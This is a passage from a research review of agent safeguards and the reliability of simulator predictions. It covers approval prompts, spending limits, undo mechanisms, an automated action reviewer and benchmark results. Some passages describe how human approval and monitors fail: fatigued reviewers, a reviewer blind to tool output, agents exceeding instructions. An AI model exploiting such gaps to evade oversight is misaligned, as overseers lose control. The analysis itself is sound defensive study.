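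No single transaction can cover work that spans several services. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that deal with this. During planning, SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, it runs these actions in reverse order. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has executed, and a separate undo agent reverses them, most recent first.

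Reversing an action also requires correcting the agent's record of it. If a tool restores a deleted file but the history still shows the file as deleted, the agent has another false record of its environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids this by restoring the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent does not repeat it.

### Permissions, spending limits and repeated payments

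Permissions restrict what an agent can do regardless of what it believes. On an ordinary Unix machine, only an administrator can delete programs from `/bin`, so an agent running under a normal user account would have received "permission denied" errors from the clean-up command. The six agencies recommend giving an agent the least access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job is done. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing credentials only when they are needed. They also advise preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

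It is hard to decide in advance what a task requires. Zhong and colleagues found that fixed policies tend to be either loose enough to allow serious damage or so strict that they block legitimate work and users switch them off. Limits on computing resources have a similar drawback. Imgrund and colleagues note that a time limit can stop a legitimate program halfway through and leave the system in an unexpected state.

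For payments, the owner can set a spending limit, ideally through the bank or card issuer so that the agent can't change it. The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. If an agent wrongly believes that 500 customers are each owed a $90 refund, a limit of $100 per payment lets all $45,000 through. A daily limit of $1,000 stops the agent after 11 refunds. Waghmare and Sufi suggest such a budget for actions the owner can compensate for at a known cost. The agent may spend it freely but must ask before exceeding it.

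A payment hold makes an otherwise irreversible payment reversible for a few hours or days. The agent submits the payment, but the money doesn't leave until the hold ends, and the owner can cancel before then. The hold helps only if a person or program checks the pending payment against real records in that time.

If a payment request times out, an agent may repeat it even though the first request went through. An idempotency key prevents the repeat from charging the customer twice. The program that runs the agent attaches a unique key to the payment, and the payment service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of making another charge.

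With the key in place, the agent can safely retry even if it wrongly believes the first payment failed, as long as the retry uses the original key. A language model that writes a new request might also generate a new key, so it is safer for the surrounding program to create one key per invoice and reuse it. Services may delete keys after a time, so a very late retry could still pay twice. The key also offers no protection if the first payment goes to the wrong account.

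### Approving a simulated preview

Developers often address the remaining risk by requiring a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. The agencies recommend this for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

The value of the approval depends on what the person sees. An owner reviewing the clean-up command might see the command, a predicted output with no errors, and a note with the simulator's guess that it removes old build files. Unless the owner remembers that the variable has no value on this machine, the approval adds no information, but the record now shows that a person confirmed the action was safe.

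Qian and colleagues describe a related failure in agents answering questions about images, which mostly used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. When the guess was wrong, the simulator could reinforce the error by producing a plausible scene that matched it. The researchers suggest simulating several competing guesses and comparing each with what the agent can observe. An approval screen could similarly show one prediction with the variable set and one with it empty. Better still, it could show something real, such as the variable's value or the list of changed files that YoloFS collects after running the command.

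Makers of cryptocurrency wallets already face this problem, because many wallets simulate a transaction and show the user the expected result. MetaMask, a wallet provider, warns that a malicious contract can detect the simulation, behave harmlessly during it, and drain the user's funds after the user approves. Its remedy is to block a transaction if its real behaviour departs from the preview the user approved. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal, a suggested change to the Ethereum blockchain, would let a transaction end with assertions that check its net effect on balances and other data. This approach suits blockchains because they can cancel a whole transaction if a condition fails at the end, whereas a mail server cannot cancel a message when the recipient reacts differently than predicted.

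People often miss danger even when an approval prompt plainly shows it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real owners. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was introducing an automated check to replace the prompts.

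Approval can still be worthwhile at these rates if the stakes are high enough. Suppose each review costs $0.50 in staff time. If reviewers caught 13.6% of wrong payments, reviewing the $4,000 invoice would save about $10.90 on average, while reviewing a $100 payment would save only $0.27. Reviewing every payment would also tire the reviewers, so they would catch fewer errors in the large ones.

Owners can measure how well their reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends occasionally sending reviewers proposals that contain a material error and are blocked from taking effect even if approved. If reviewers routinely approve these, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy allows.

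### Delay, cost and approval fatigue

Critics object that these protections slow agents down and cost money. A hold can make a legitimate payment late. If an agent is repairing a website during an outage, each minute spent waiting for approval adds to the cost, so $c$ may be far more than five cents.

Approval fatigue is the more serious objection, because it can make a safeguard harmful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends five hundred. The second can be less safe, because each referral uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve without reading. The argument is based on modelling, not experiments on human reviewers, but it is consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured. Users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new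 users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had moved from approving each step to watching the work.

Defenders reply that the owner can limit the most burdensome controls to irreversible actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Anthropic's figures suggest that asking for approval only before irreversible actions would produce few prompts. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified the calls from their context, and almost half came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. The share would probably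 be much higher for agents that handle payments or customer emails.

A test by Waghmare and Sufi gives less support to the reply. They sorted actions by reversibility and replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs, many from customer service and similar work. Requiring approval for everything the agent could not exactly restore, and for some data transfers, would have produced 1,904 prompts. Requiring approval for every action that changed anything would have produced 1,895. Requiring it only for high-severity actions would have reduced the number to 1,087. But on 29 recorded attacks, this third rule would have stopped the agent at the harmful action in only nine cases, compared with 18 for the rule that covered every change. Those attacks were deliberate, so the numbers for honest mistakes may differ.

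People also disagree about which actions need safeguards. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's reversibility ratings with the help of an AI system, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible, which is the safer default but adds prompts.

Some controls, such as a recoverable delete, an idempotency key or a preset spending limit, interrupt nobody until something goes wrong. A sandbox can also replace many approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, though this is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

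Another option is to have a second model review actions. In the tester experiment, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check skips both read-only actions and file edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. In an earlier evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

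This reviewer can miss fabricated states. To keep hostile text from influencing it, Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

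## How often simulators are wrong, and about which actions

The less accurate a simulator is, the more an agent's owner has to rely on checks, permissions and backups. The owner can't judge how much from average accuracy alone, because a simulator may be accurate on harmless queries but inaccurate on deletions and payments, where the agent most needs correct predictions.

### AgentWorldBench

*Qwen-AgentWorld* compares its model with others on its own test, AgentWorldBench. The test has 2,170 samples from seven kinds of environment, recorded while five leading models worked as agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks. In each sample, the simulator receives the history so far and the agent's next action, and has to predict what the real environment returned.

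A language model then compares the prediction with the real observation. It rates the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency with earlier turns, realism, and completeness without padding. The final score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to 0–100.

The top score, 58.71 for the larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld, combines marks for factuality with marks for other qualities, so it isn't the percentage of predictions that were right. A prediction with the lowest mark for factuality and full marks for everything else would still average 4.2 points out of 5. All three models that the developers tried as judges gave the highest marks for format and consistency and the lowest for factuality. Over the last stage of training, the smaller version's factuality rose only from 2.03 to 2.26 points, while its consistency reached 3.10, so its output looked more like a real result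 than its facts warranted.

Search was the hardest domain for every model. The best search score was 37.82, compared with 68.49 for software engineering and 70.10 for MCP tools. Web content changes constantly, and a simulator has to make up any content it can't reproduce from its training data.

The scoring is also as lenient as in Qwen-AgentWorld's training. The judge accepts any plausible content for files, folders and settings that existed before the session.

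But these are often the facts that matter to an agent about to delete something. Suppose it uses the simulator to predict what an old folder contains. The simulator lists three log files, but the folder actually holds the owner's only copy of a manuscript. The invented listing could score well, and the agent would treat the folder as safe to delete.

### Exact results for 700 hard scripts

Imgrund and colleagues graded predictions more strictly. They ran 700 short scripts in a sandbox, which stopped any script that ran for more than 30 seconds or used too much memory. Two simulators, the smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), had to predict the exact text each script would print and its exit code, the number that indicates success or failure.

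A language model wrote the scripts to be difficult, with 100 for each of seven likely sources of error, so the results are closer to a simulator's worst case than to its performance on everyday commands. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the scripts test | Qwen-AgentWorld, exit code | Qwen-AgentWorld, output | CWM, exit code | CWM, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that looks as if it does something else | 100 | 91 | 90 | 31 |
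| Stray instructions in the text | 100 | 96 | 99 | 55 |
| Heavy computation | 72 | 48 | 56 | 31 |
| Chance and timing | 94 | 31 | 92 | 9 |
| Recently changed commands | 95 | 41 | 85 | 9 |
| Networks, devices and other outside facts | 87 | 5 | 93 | 11 |
| Very long output | 87 | 25 | 26 | 16 |
| All scripts | 91 | 48 | 77 | 23 |

Accuracy on exit codes makes the simulators look much better than they are, because 612 of the 700 scripts finished without an error. A program that always predicted success would have scored 87%. Qwen-AgentWorld beat that by about four points, and CWM fell ten points short of it. Part of CWM's shortfall came from scripts with very long output, where both simulators tended to get stuck repeating themselves and never gave an exit code.

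Both simulators were much less accurate on scripts that failed. Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right exit code for 97% of the clean runs, but for only 49% of the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory and four of the 13 that ended in an error. CWM's figures were 88%, 1% and one of 13. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that both simulators are biased towards predicting success. The estimate from the 75 scripts is more precise than the one from the 13 errors, since four out of 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 61%.

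Of the 700 scripts, 12.6% failed. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted success for about 594 scripts and predicted the wrong code for about 47 that failed. If it predicted success for all 47, then 7.3% of its success predictions were wrong, and an agent that ran only the scripts predicted to succeed would have cut its failure rate by somewhat less than half. The same calculation for CWM gives 13.8%, so following its predictions would not have lowered the failure rate.

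The simulators were particularly bad at predicting run time. When asked for estimates with the time limit raised to an hour, both guessed too low in 95% of cases. CWM predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts and Qwen-AgentWorld for 19%, although many took tens of minutes and 21% had not finished after an hour. One script calculated a value of the Ackermann function, which takes an enormous number of steps even for small inputs. Qwen-AgentWorld gave the correct value, 65533, probably because it was in the training data, but the prediction was wrong because the real script was still running after an hour.

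A simulator can predict the correct exit code and still be wrong about the machine. Both simulators reported that the network interface eth0 was up although it did not exist, and the command still ended with the code for success. This pattern explains the row of the table with the largest gap between exit codes and outputs, outside facts, where Qwen-AgentWorld got 87% of exit codes right and 5% of outputs.

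Both measures would have missed the error with the clean-up command, because they would have given a perfect score to a simulator that predicted success with no output. A test can detect this kind of error only if it compares the system's predicted state with its real state.

### Actions that change something

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. Its 400 samples come from 167 small software systems, such as a fund manager's records or a login service. The simulator must predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. It receives the complete stored data, the tool call, and the tool's code, so almost nothing relevant is hidden from it. An agent's simulator would normally have far less information.

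The seven models correctly predicted the resulting data 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Letting the models reason at length before answering barely helped, with accuracy of 19% to 25%. In a larger set of samples, accuracy was 53% to 81% for calls that changed one value, 22% to 39% for two values, and 1% to 6% for five.

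The decline partly reversed at seven changes, because many of those calls repeated one simple change, such as blocking a week of dates in a calendar. Scoring is all-or-nothing, so one wrong value out of five counts as a complete failure. In one sample, confirming a one-time login code changed five values, including the time of confirmation. One model got every value right except the time, which it could not have known, while GPT-5.4 predicted no changes at all. Only 23% to 28% of failed predictions with three or more changes involved a value that the system generates as it runs, so most of the errors need another explanation. Models often missed side effects. When a call should have created a new record, such as a log entry, 68% to 79% of failed predictions left it out.

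The simulator's reply was often correct even when its prediction of the underlying data was wrong. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong predictions involving three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. An agent cannot tell from a reply such as "Task marked as completed" that the predicted data is wrong.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models have more trouble predicting changes than reading the current state. It defines a hallucination as a claim that is false of a fully specified reference world, and tests models on grid-based games, chess and terminal sessions, where a program can work out the right answers. In the grid games, GPT-5.5 was wrong about 0.4% of the facts directly in view, but about 25.3% of questions on cause and effect, such as what would happen after a move. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.7% and 20.1%.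 Extra reasoning raised Opus's error rate on cause and effect to 25.2%.

Some of the harder cause-and-effect levels contained notice boards that contradicted what the player could see. Models tended to rely on the boards, which may explain some of the errors. In the terminal tests, built from 110 software tasks, models also had trouble recognising when the session did not contain enough information to answer, but GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes of that kind in the grid games. A model's caution in a simple game is apparently a poor predictor of its caution on a real machine.

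Simulators thus do best on actions that change nothing, which an agent has the least need to simulate.

### Newer and stronger models

The most recent of these tests, *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026), gave 20 models 1,632 tasks from programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each model is given a session and a final action, and predicts what the environment returns. A program checks the prediction against the result of executing the action, and a language model judges only the cases that the program cannot decide.

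GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.57% of its predictions correct, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.13%. All the models failed the same 631 tasks. Four Claude models refused many tasks because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and refusals count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 26.35% overall but about 45% on the tasks it answered, which may have been easier than the rest.

The smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld came 15th on GlobeBench with 14.46%, though on AgentWorldBench it had scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and close to the best models. One likely reason for the gap is that its developers had trained it with the five-part marking scheme that AgentWorldBench uses. Another is that AgentWorldBench gives partial credit and GlobeBench does not. Saban and colleagues work for Patronus AI, which makes its own simulator, but that simulator came only 19th, with 5.21%.

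As in EnvSimBench, accuracy depended heavily on what the action changed. The 20 models averaged 43.49% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things named in it, and 5.10% when it also changed things not named in it. For instance, deleting a customer's account might also cancel that customer's orders. GPT-6 Astra reached 34.29% on actions of this last kind.

The 5.10% figure probably exaggerates the effect of side effects alone. Nearly all the tasks in that group are long artificial audits. The model must follow hundreds of earlier steps, and a single wrong value makes the whole answer fail. In one audit, the outcome depended on a number that the session never printed. The first step, 720 steps earlier, gave the formulas for applying this number, and later actions set or changed it 49 times. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that the number was 89. Grok 4.6 got 262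 and then applied every rule correctly to that wrong number.

GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and three other leading models almost always returned well-formed data, so the format of their output did not show when a prediction was wrong. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player would craft an item successfully. The attempt failed because earlier moves had used up the player's crafting quota, which had been set eleven turns before. The prediction would have been reasonable from the last move alone.

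### Do simulators expect success too often?

The crafting example fits the bias that Imgrund and colleagues found, but other results suggest the opposite. All 20 models in GlobeBench were correct more often when the true result was an error or a refusal (53.16%) than when the action succeeded (16.16%). Saban and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the tasks, because tasks that end in an error are mostly short and change nothing. Among tasks built the same way, the gap shrinks to 4.57 points. In EnvSimBench, every model correctly left the data unchanged in all 20 samples where the call failed.

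Simulators also report false failures. In another EnvSimBench sample, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models wrongly rejected them for having invalid latitudes. A fourth rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The tool's code would not have rejected them for either reason.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* separately tested simulators on commands that were bound to fail, such as deleting a file that does not exist. It selected cases whose outcome followed from the recorded session, so the simulators had the information they needed. In the terminal, GPT-5.4 predicted an error in 88.7% of these cases and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model in 77.7%.

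The findings may differ because some failures have causes the simulator can see and others don't. When the cause is in the data or the history, current models often detect it, and sometimes flag a problem that isn't there. Many of the failures in Imgrund and colleagues' scripts depended on the machine's speed, its memory or the versions of its programs. Without visible signs of a problem, a simulator predicts the usual outcome, which for most commands is success. None of the studies tested this explanation directly, and it does not account for every failure, since some of the scripts that ran out of time contained visible endless loops. If it is right, the bias toward predicting success is strongest on unfamiliar machines, where an agent has most reason to consult a simulator.

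### Errors that better models can remove

Imgrund and colleagues separate weaknesses of today's language models from limits that apply to any simulator. Misreading code is a weakness of today's models. On scripts that looked as if they did something else, Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted 91% of the outputs and CWM 31%, which shows that a model can do well on this task. Losing count in long outputs is also fixable. When asked to simulate a script that prints "hello" a million times, Qwen-AgentWorld wrote the word 18,380 times, but a simulator that could describe the output instead of typing it would avoid this error.

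Such errors are becoming rarer. GlobeBench includes only tasks whose answer follows from the visible session, so in principle a good enough model could solve all of them. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 25.18%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved nearly twice as many. Specialised training helps too. Liu, Hui and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to predict changes in data. It got 45.3% of EnvSimBench right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, but it was no better than the large models at calls that changed five or more values.

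Other errors would remain even with a perfect model. If $h$ is everything the simulator has seen and $a$ is the action, the largest share of observations $o$ that any simulator can predict exactly is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{o}\ \Pr(o \mid h, a)\right]$$

A perfect simulator always predicts the most likely observation, so it is wrong whenever a less likely one occurs. If 80% of machines have an interface called eth0 and nothing in the history distinguishes them from the rest, no simulator can predict the name correctly for more than 80% of machines. If three processes race to write one letter each and all six orders are equally likely, a simulator can expect to predict the order correctly at most one time in six.

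Unknown local facts, chance and run time all limit a simulator's accuracy, but they need different remedies. More information helps with local facts. Trace2Env, for example, is a simulator that consults recordings of past sessions. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* reports that giving a simulator these recordings and a lasting record of the current session improved all five qualities that AgentWorldBench measures, across nine environments. To learn a fact about one particular machine, the agent has to query that machine.

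An agent cannot find out beforehand how a race between processes will end or exactly when a payment will go through. Many errors in predicting these outcomes are harmless, since a timestamp off by a few seconds seldom affects whether an action is safe. However, none of these benchmarks weights a mistake by the damage it could do, so a wrong timestamp and a wrong account number can count the same.

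Some errors in predicting run time are unavoidable, but a better model could avoid others. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so no simulator can always predict run times. The speed and load of the machine add uncertainty. But a better model could still learn not to predict one second for a calculation that takes twenty minutes. When the run time matters, the agent can run the program with a time limit, if stopping it halfway would do no harm.

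An adversary can choose inputs that a simulator is likely to mispredict, so the simulator's accuracy on ordinary actions overstates how much an agent can trust it under attack.

Progress on benchmarks such as GlobeBench is therefore little evidence that a model can predict what the clean-up command will do. A model could solve all 1,632 tasks and still be unable to tell whether `GITHUB_WORKSPACE` has a value on a machine it has never seen. Greater knowledge can even cause errors. Both of Imgrund and colleagues' simulators made a wrong prediction because they had learned about a new `du` option that the test machine's older version lacked.

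## Whether agents act on false predictions

A simulator's mistakes do harm only if they change what the agent does. A false prediction adds little or no harm if the agent ignores it or would have made the same mistake without it. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare what the same agent does when given the false prediction with what it does when given a true one or none.

### One planner, different notes

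Chen and Chen made this comparison in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. They kept a WebDreamer-style planner fixed and varied only the note attached to each candidate action. If $h$ is the history, $a_k$ a candidate action and $n_k$ its note, the language model's rating of the action is

$$s_k = \sum_{r=1}^{9} r \cdot \Pr(r \mid h, a_k, n_k)$$

This is the average of the digits 1 to 9, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It can show a small effect that a single whole-number rating would miss.

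ALFWorld suits the experiment because a conventional planning program, given the location of every object, can compute the shortest way to finish from any point. A choice counts as correct if it leaves the fewest remaining steps. The researchers took 1,590 decisions from 267 games, replacing some of the program's moves with random ones so that the agent would also face situations where something had already gone wrong. Each decision had four candidates: the program's move, two other possible moves, and one that was impossible at that point, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had left. Choosing at random would be correct about 26% of the time.

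They tested three open models, Llama-8B, Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. Each model rated the candidates with several kinds of note:

- **Generic text** is neutral filler of the same length as a prediction. It tests whether extra words matter by themselves.
- **Intent** describes what the action is for, without predicting its outcome.
- **Self-written prediction** is the model's own forecast of what the game will show.
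- **Shuffled predictions** are the same forecasts, swapped among the four candidates.
- **True outcome** is the game's real response, which the researchers obtained by replaying the game.
- **Flipped outcome** reverses the truth. Actions that work get the note "Nothing happens.", and the impossible action gets a message of success.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Note | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
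|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Generic text | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Intent | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Self-written prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Shuffled predictions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Flipped outcome | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| True outcome | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

False predictions can change what these models choose. True outcomes raised accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 points, and flipped outcomes lowered it by 7.5 to 9.8. Flipped outcomes also raised the share of chosen actions that were impossible, from 20.7% to 30.1% for Llama-8B, from 3.7% to 12.4% for Qwen-27B, and from 2.6% to 9.1% for Gemma-31B.

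But the models did not always follow the notes. With flipped outcomes, the impossible action was usually the only one of the four that seemed to have any effect, so a model that relied only on the notes would have picked it most of the time. The two larger models picked it in only about one decision in ten, probably because the history contradicted the notes, for example by showing that the agent had already left the shelf. An agent on an unfamiliar machine may have no such evidence.

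How the planner presents the notes also matters. When Llama-8B had to select the best of four candidates presented side by side with their notes, flipped outcomes cut its accuracy from 70.3% to 44.4%.

### Predictions the agent writes for itself

Predictions that the models wrote themselves changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, although many were false. Llama-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as having worked, compared with 25% for Qwen-27B and 27% for Gemma-31B. But even Gemma-31B, the largest of the three, predicted an arrival 98% of the time when the action was to go where the agent already was.

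Llama-8B made the same mistake at the garbage can. It would otherwise have picked up the CD, but it predicted that a move would end in an arrival and chose that pointless move instead. The CD was there, so the prediction was false only in suggesting that the move would accomplish something.

A false note can therefore reverse a good decision, but other notes helped, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Llama-8B's notes raised accuracy by 10.7 points when it was right about whether each of the four actions would work. All three models' notes lowered accuracy when the model was wrong about at least one action.

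Chen and Chen say the overall effect is small because the same model writes the note and rates the action. If the model doesn't detect that an action is impossible, neither its note nor its rating will reflect this. If it does, it usually rates the action low even without the note. Most of Qwen-27B's warnings of failure came in decisions where it had ranked the impossible action last without notes. Its notes warned of failure in 83.6% of those decisions, but in only 62.3% of the others.

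Predictions from a different model could help or harm an agent more than its own predictions did. With Qwen-27B's predictions, Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5.0 points and its share of impossible choices fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. With Llama-8B's predictions, Qwen-27B's accuracy fell by 3.3 points and Gemma-31B's by 2.5. A developer who attaches a small, cheap simulator to a strong agent may therefore get worse decisions than the agent would have made alone.

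The researchers also asked each model to check an action's preconditions before predicting its outcome. This cut the share of impossible actions described as successful to 32% for Llama-8B, 11% for Qwen-27B and 3% for Gemma-31B. But Llama-8B also began describing about a quarter of the possible actions as failures, and only Qwen-27B's choices improved, by 1.3 points. When the researchers instead used the game to correct each note on whether the action would work, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama-8B, 2.1 for Qwen-27B and 2.3 for Gemma-31B. This supports the case for grounding, since checking with the real environment helped all three models, while self-checking improved the choices of only one.

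### Mostly wrong, but helpful over a whole game

A second experiment suggested the opposite about self-written predictions. The two larger models played 134 full games of up to 40 steps. At each step, the model proposed an action eight times, and the planner rated the four most frequent proposals. The table gives the percentage of games completed.

| How the agent chose | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
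| Took the model's first choice, with no ratings | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Rated actions without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Rated actions with intent notes | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Rated actions with past observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Rated actions with self-written predictions | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Rated actions with true outcomes | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Qwen-27B's own predictions raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as high as true outcomes did. But when it followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time.

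Gemma-31B performed worse when it rated possible actions than when it took its first choice each time. Adding predictions raised its score by six points, which only brought it back to roughly its first-choice level.

Qwen-27B's predictions were mostly wrong, but they helped partly because their hit rate was 32%, while a first visit to a place without notes revealed the object only 16% of the time. The notes also helped the model keep track of places it had already searched. The share of moves that returned to such a place fell from 39% to 32%, and the average game shortened from 17.3 steps to 13.7.

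In one game, the agent had to find a watch and put it in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, two cabinets and the safe, then searched all twelve shelves again until it ran out of steps. With notes, it imagined a watch on an armchair and another on a dresser. It found nothing on the armchair, tried several other places, and then found a watch in a drawer, finishing in 16 steps. There was a watch on the dresser, but the agent never went there. Its predictions didn't lead it directly to a watch, but they kept it away from the shelves.

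Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions a model writes for itself mainly restate what it already knows. This adds nothing when the model faces a single choice with a short history. Later in a game, a model considering an action such as "go to shelf 4" has to search a long history for what it saw at shelf 4, and a written prediction puts that information next to the action.

Their controls support this account for Qwen-27B. Notes that repeated the agent's last observation at each destination instead of predicting gave 6.0 of the 9.0 points. Shuffling the predictions among the candidates cut success to 76.1%, so the notes had to match their actions. For Gemma-31B, repeating past observations added only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The researchers ran each set-up once, and the three-point difference between Qwen-27B's predictions and its past observations is four games.

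This benefit may not carry over to irreversible actions, because mistakes in ALFWorld are easy to recover from. An impossible action wastes one step, and a possible but poor one wastes about 1.5 on average. An agent can look in the wrong cabinet two times out of three and still finish quickly, since each wrong guess rules out a place. If predictions gave an agent the same improvement in picking the right bank account for a payment, from 16% to 32%, it would still send the money to the wrong account about two times out of three.

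Repeating past observations seems to be a safer way to get much of the benefit. A repeated observation can be out of date, but it describes something the agent once saw. Chen and Chen also warn that agents trusting their own optimistic predictions may cause unintended side effects in real systems.

### Agents with an accurate simulator

Agents can also make poor use of predictions that are true. Qian and colleagues tested nine models that understand images on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, finding things in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Each model did the tasks without a simulator, with the option of using one, and under instructions to use one before every action. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so it made no errors.

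The option to simulate first lowered the average success rate of six models, made no difference to one, and raised the other two by one and two points. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%. The best result was on the frozen lake, where GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 89%. This fits the case for simulating first, since one wrong move there can drop the agent through a hole and end the game.

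According to the paper's abstract, some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure comes from a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator that could be wrong. In the four tasks with an exact simulator, models used it at least once in 7% to nearly 100% of episodes, and five of the nine models did so in fewer than 28%. Instructions that favoured simulation hardly changed how often two GPT models used it.

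Qian and colleagues also report that agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Besides misreading, misuse includes simulating only one possible future and overriding a simulation with overconfident reasoning.

It is unclear how much of the drop in success came from the predictions. In the house, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of 300 episodes. Yet 46 episodes that had failed without the option succeeded with it, and 47 went from success to failure. At most one of these changes can have come from reading a prediction. The rest must have come from the longer instructions or ordinary variation between runs, which may also explain many of the other models' changes.

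Requiring simulation reduced success much more. GPT-5-mini's average success rate fell from 41% without the simulator to 16%. But each simulation used one of the 15 turns allowed per episode, and GPT-5-mini averaged 9.7 simulations and 13.3 turns per episode. It probably failed some tasks because it had too few turns left to act. GPT-5 still reached 91% on the frozen lake under the same requirement.

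The researchers' explanation is that agents don't know when to simulate or how to use the result. They found agents repeatedly planning the same move or repeating actions without progress. Training one small model on 531 successful examples made it use the simulator more and raised its success on the frozen lake from 45% to 48%. The skill did not transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

An agent that ignores true predictions from an optional simulator might ignore false ones too. The planner in Chen and Chen's experiment puts a note next to every action, so the agent cannot choose whether to see one. An agent's exposure to false predictions therefore depends partly on how its developer built the planner.

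### A planner that cannot doubt its simulator

The language models in ALFWorld could weigh a note against the history. A planning program that searches through a simulator's predictions has no such second opinion. Schwoebel and colleagues tested this kind of planner in a small simulated world where a software team ships features and deals with bugs and technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that cause trouble later. The score after 12 steps was

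$$\text{features shipped} - \text{bugs} - 0.5 \times \text{debt}$$

The planner tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed length in its simulator, chose the best one, and carried out an action in the real version of the world. When it looked three steps ahead using a simulator written as verified code, it scored 7.5, the same as when it planned with the real world's own rules. A simple rule without lookahead scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. When a language model predicted each next state, the planner scored 0.0, worse than random actions.

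The last score, 0.0, is hard to interpret because it reflects both false predictions and badly formatted ones, and the paper does not give the share of each. If the program could not read the language model's reply as a valid state, it assumed that the action had changed nothing, which could make a useful action look worthless. The language model was also so slow that the planner looked only two steps ahead. Schwoebel and colleagues say their conclusion does not depend on the formatting problem, but this one test cannot show that.

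A second comparison in the same paper avoids the problem because its simulators were statistical models that always return a usable state. The researchers trained each model on 10,000 recorded transitions and repeated the test five times.

| Simulator | Correct predictions in familiar states (%) | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 100 | 7.5 |
| Nearest recorded example | 100 | 5.7 |
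| Koopman model | 75 | 5.6 |
| Neural network | 70 | −2.6 |
| Linear model | 46 | −7.4 |

Planning with a bad simulator can clearly lead to bad actions even without formatting errors. The researchers explain that lookahead steers the agent into states the simulator has never seen. The damage depends on which actions the simulator's errors make attractive, so accuracy is a poor guide to it. In the table, the Koopman model, another way of learning how a system changes, was only slightly more accurate than the neural network, but its planner scored more than eight points higher.

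### False states that survive a failed action

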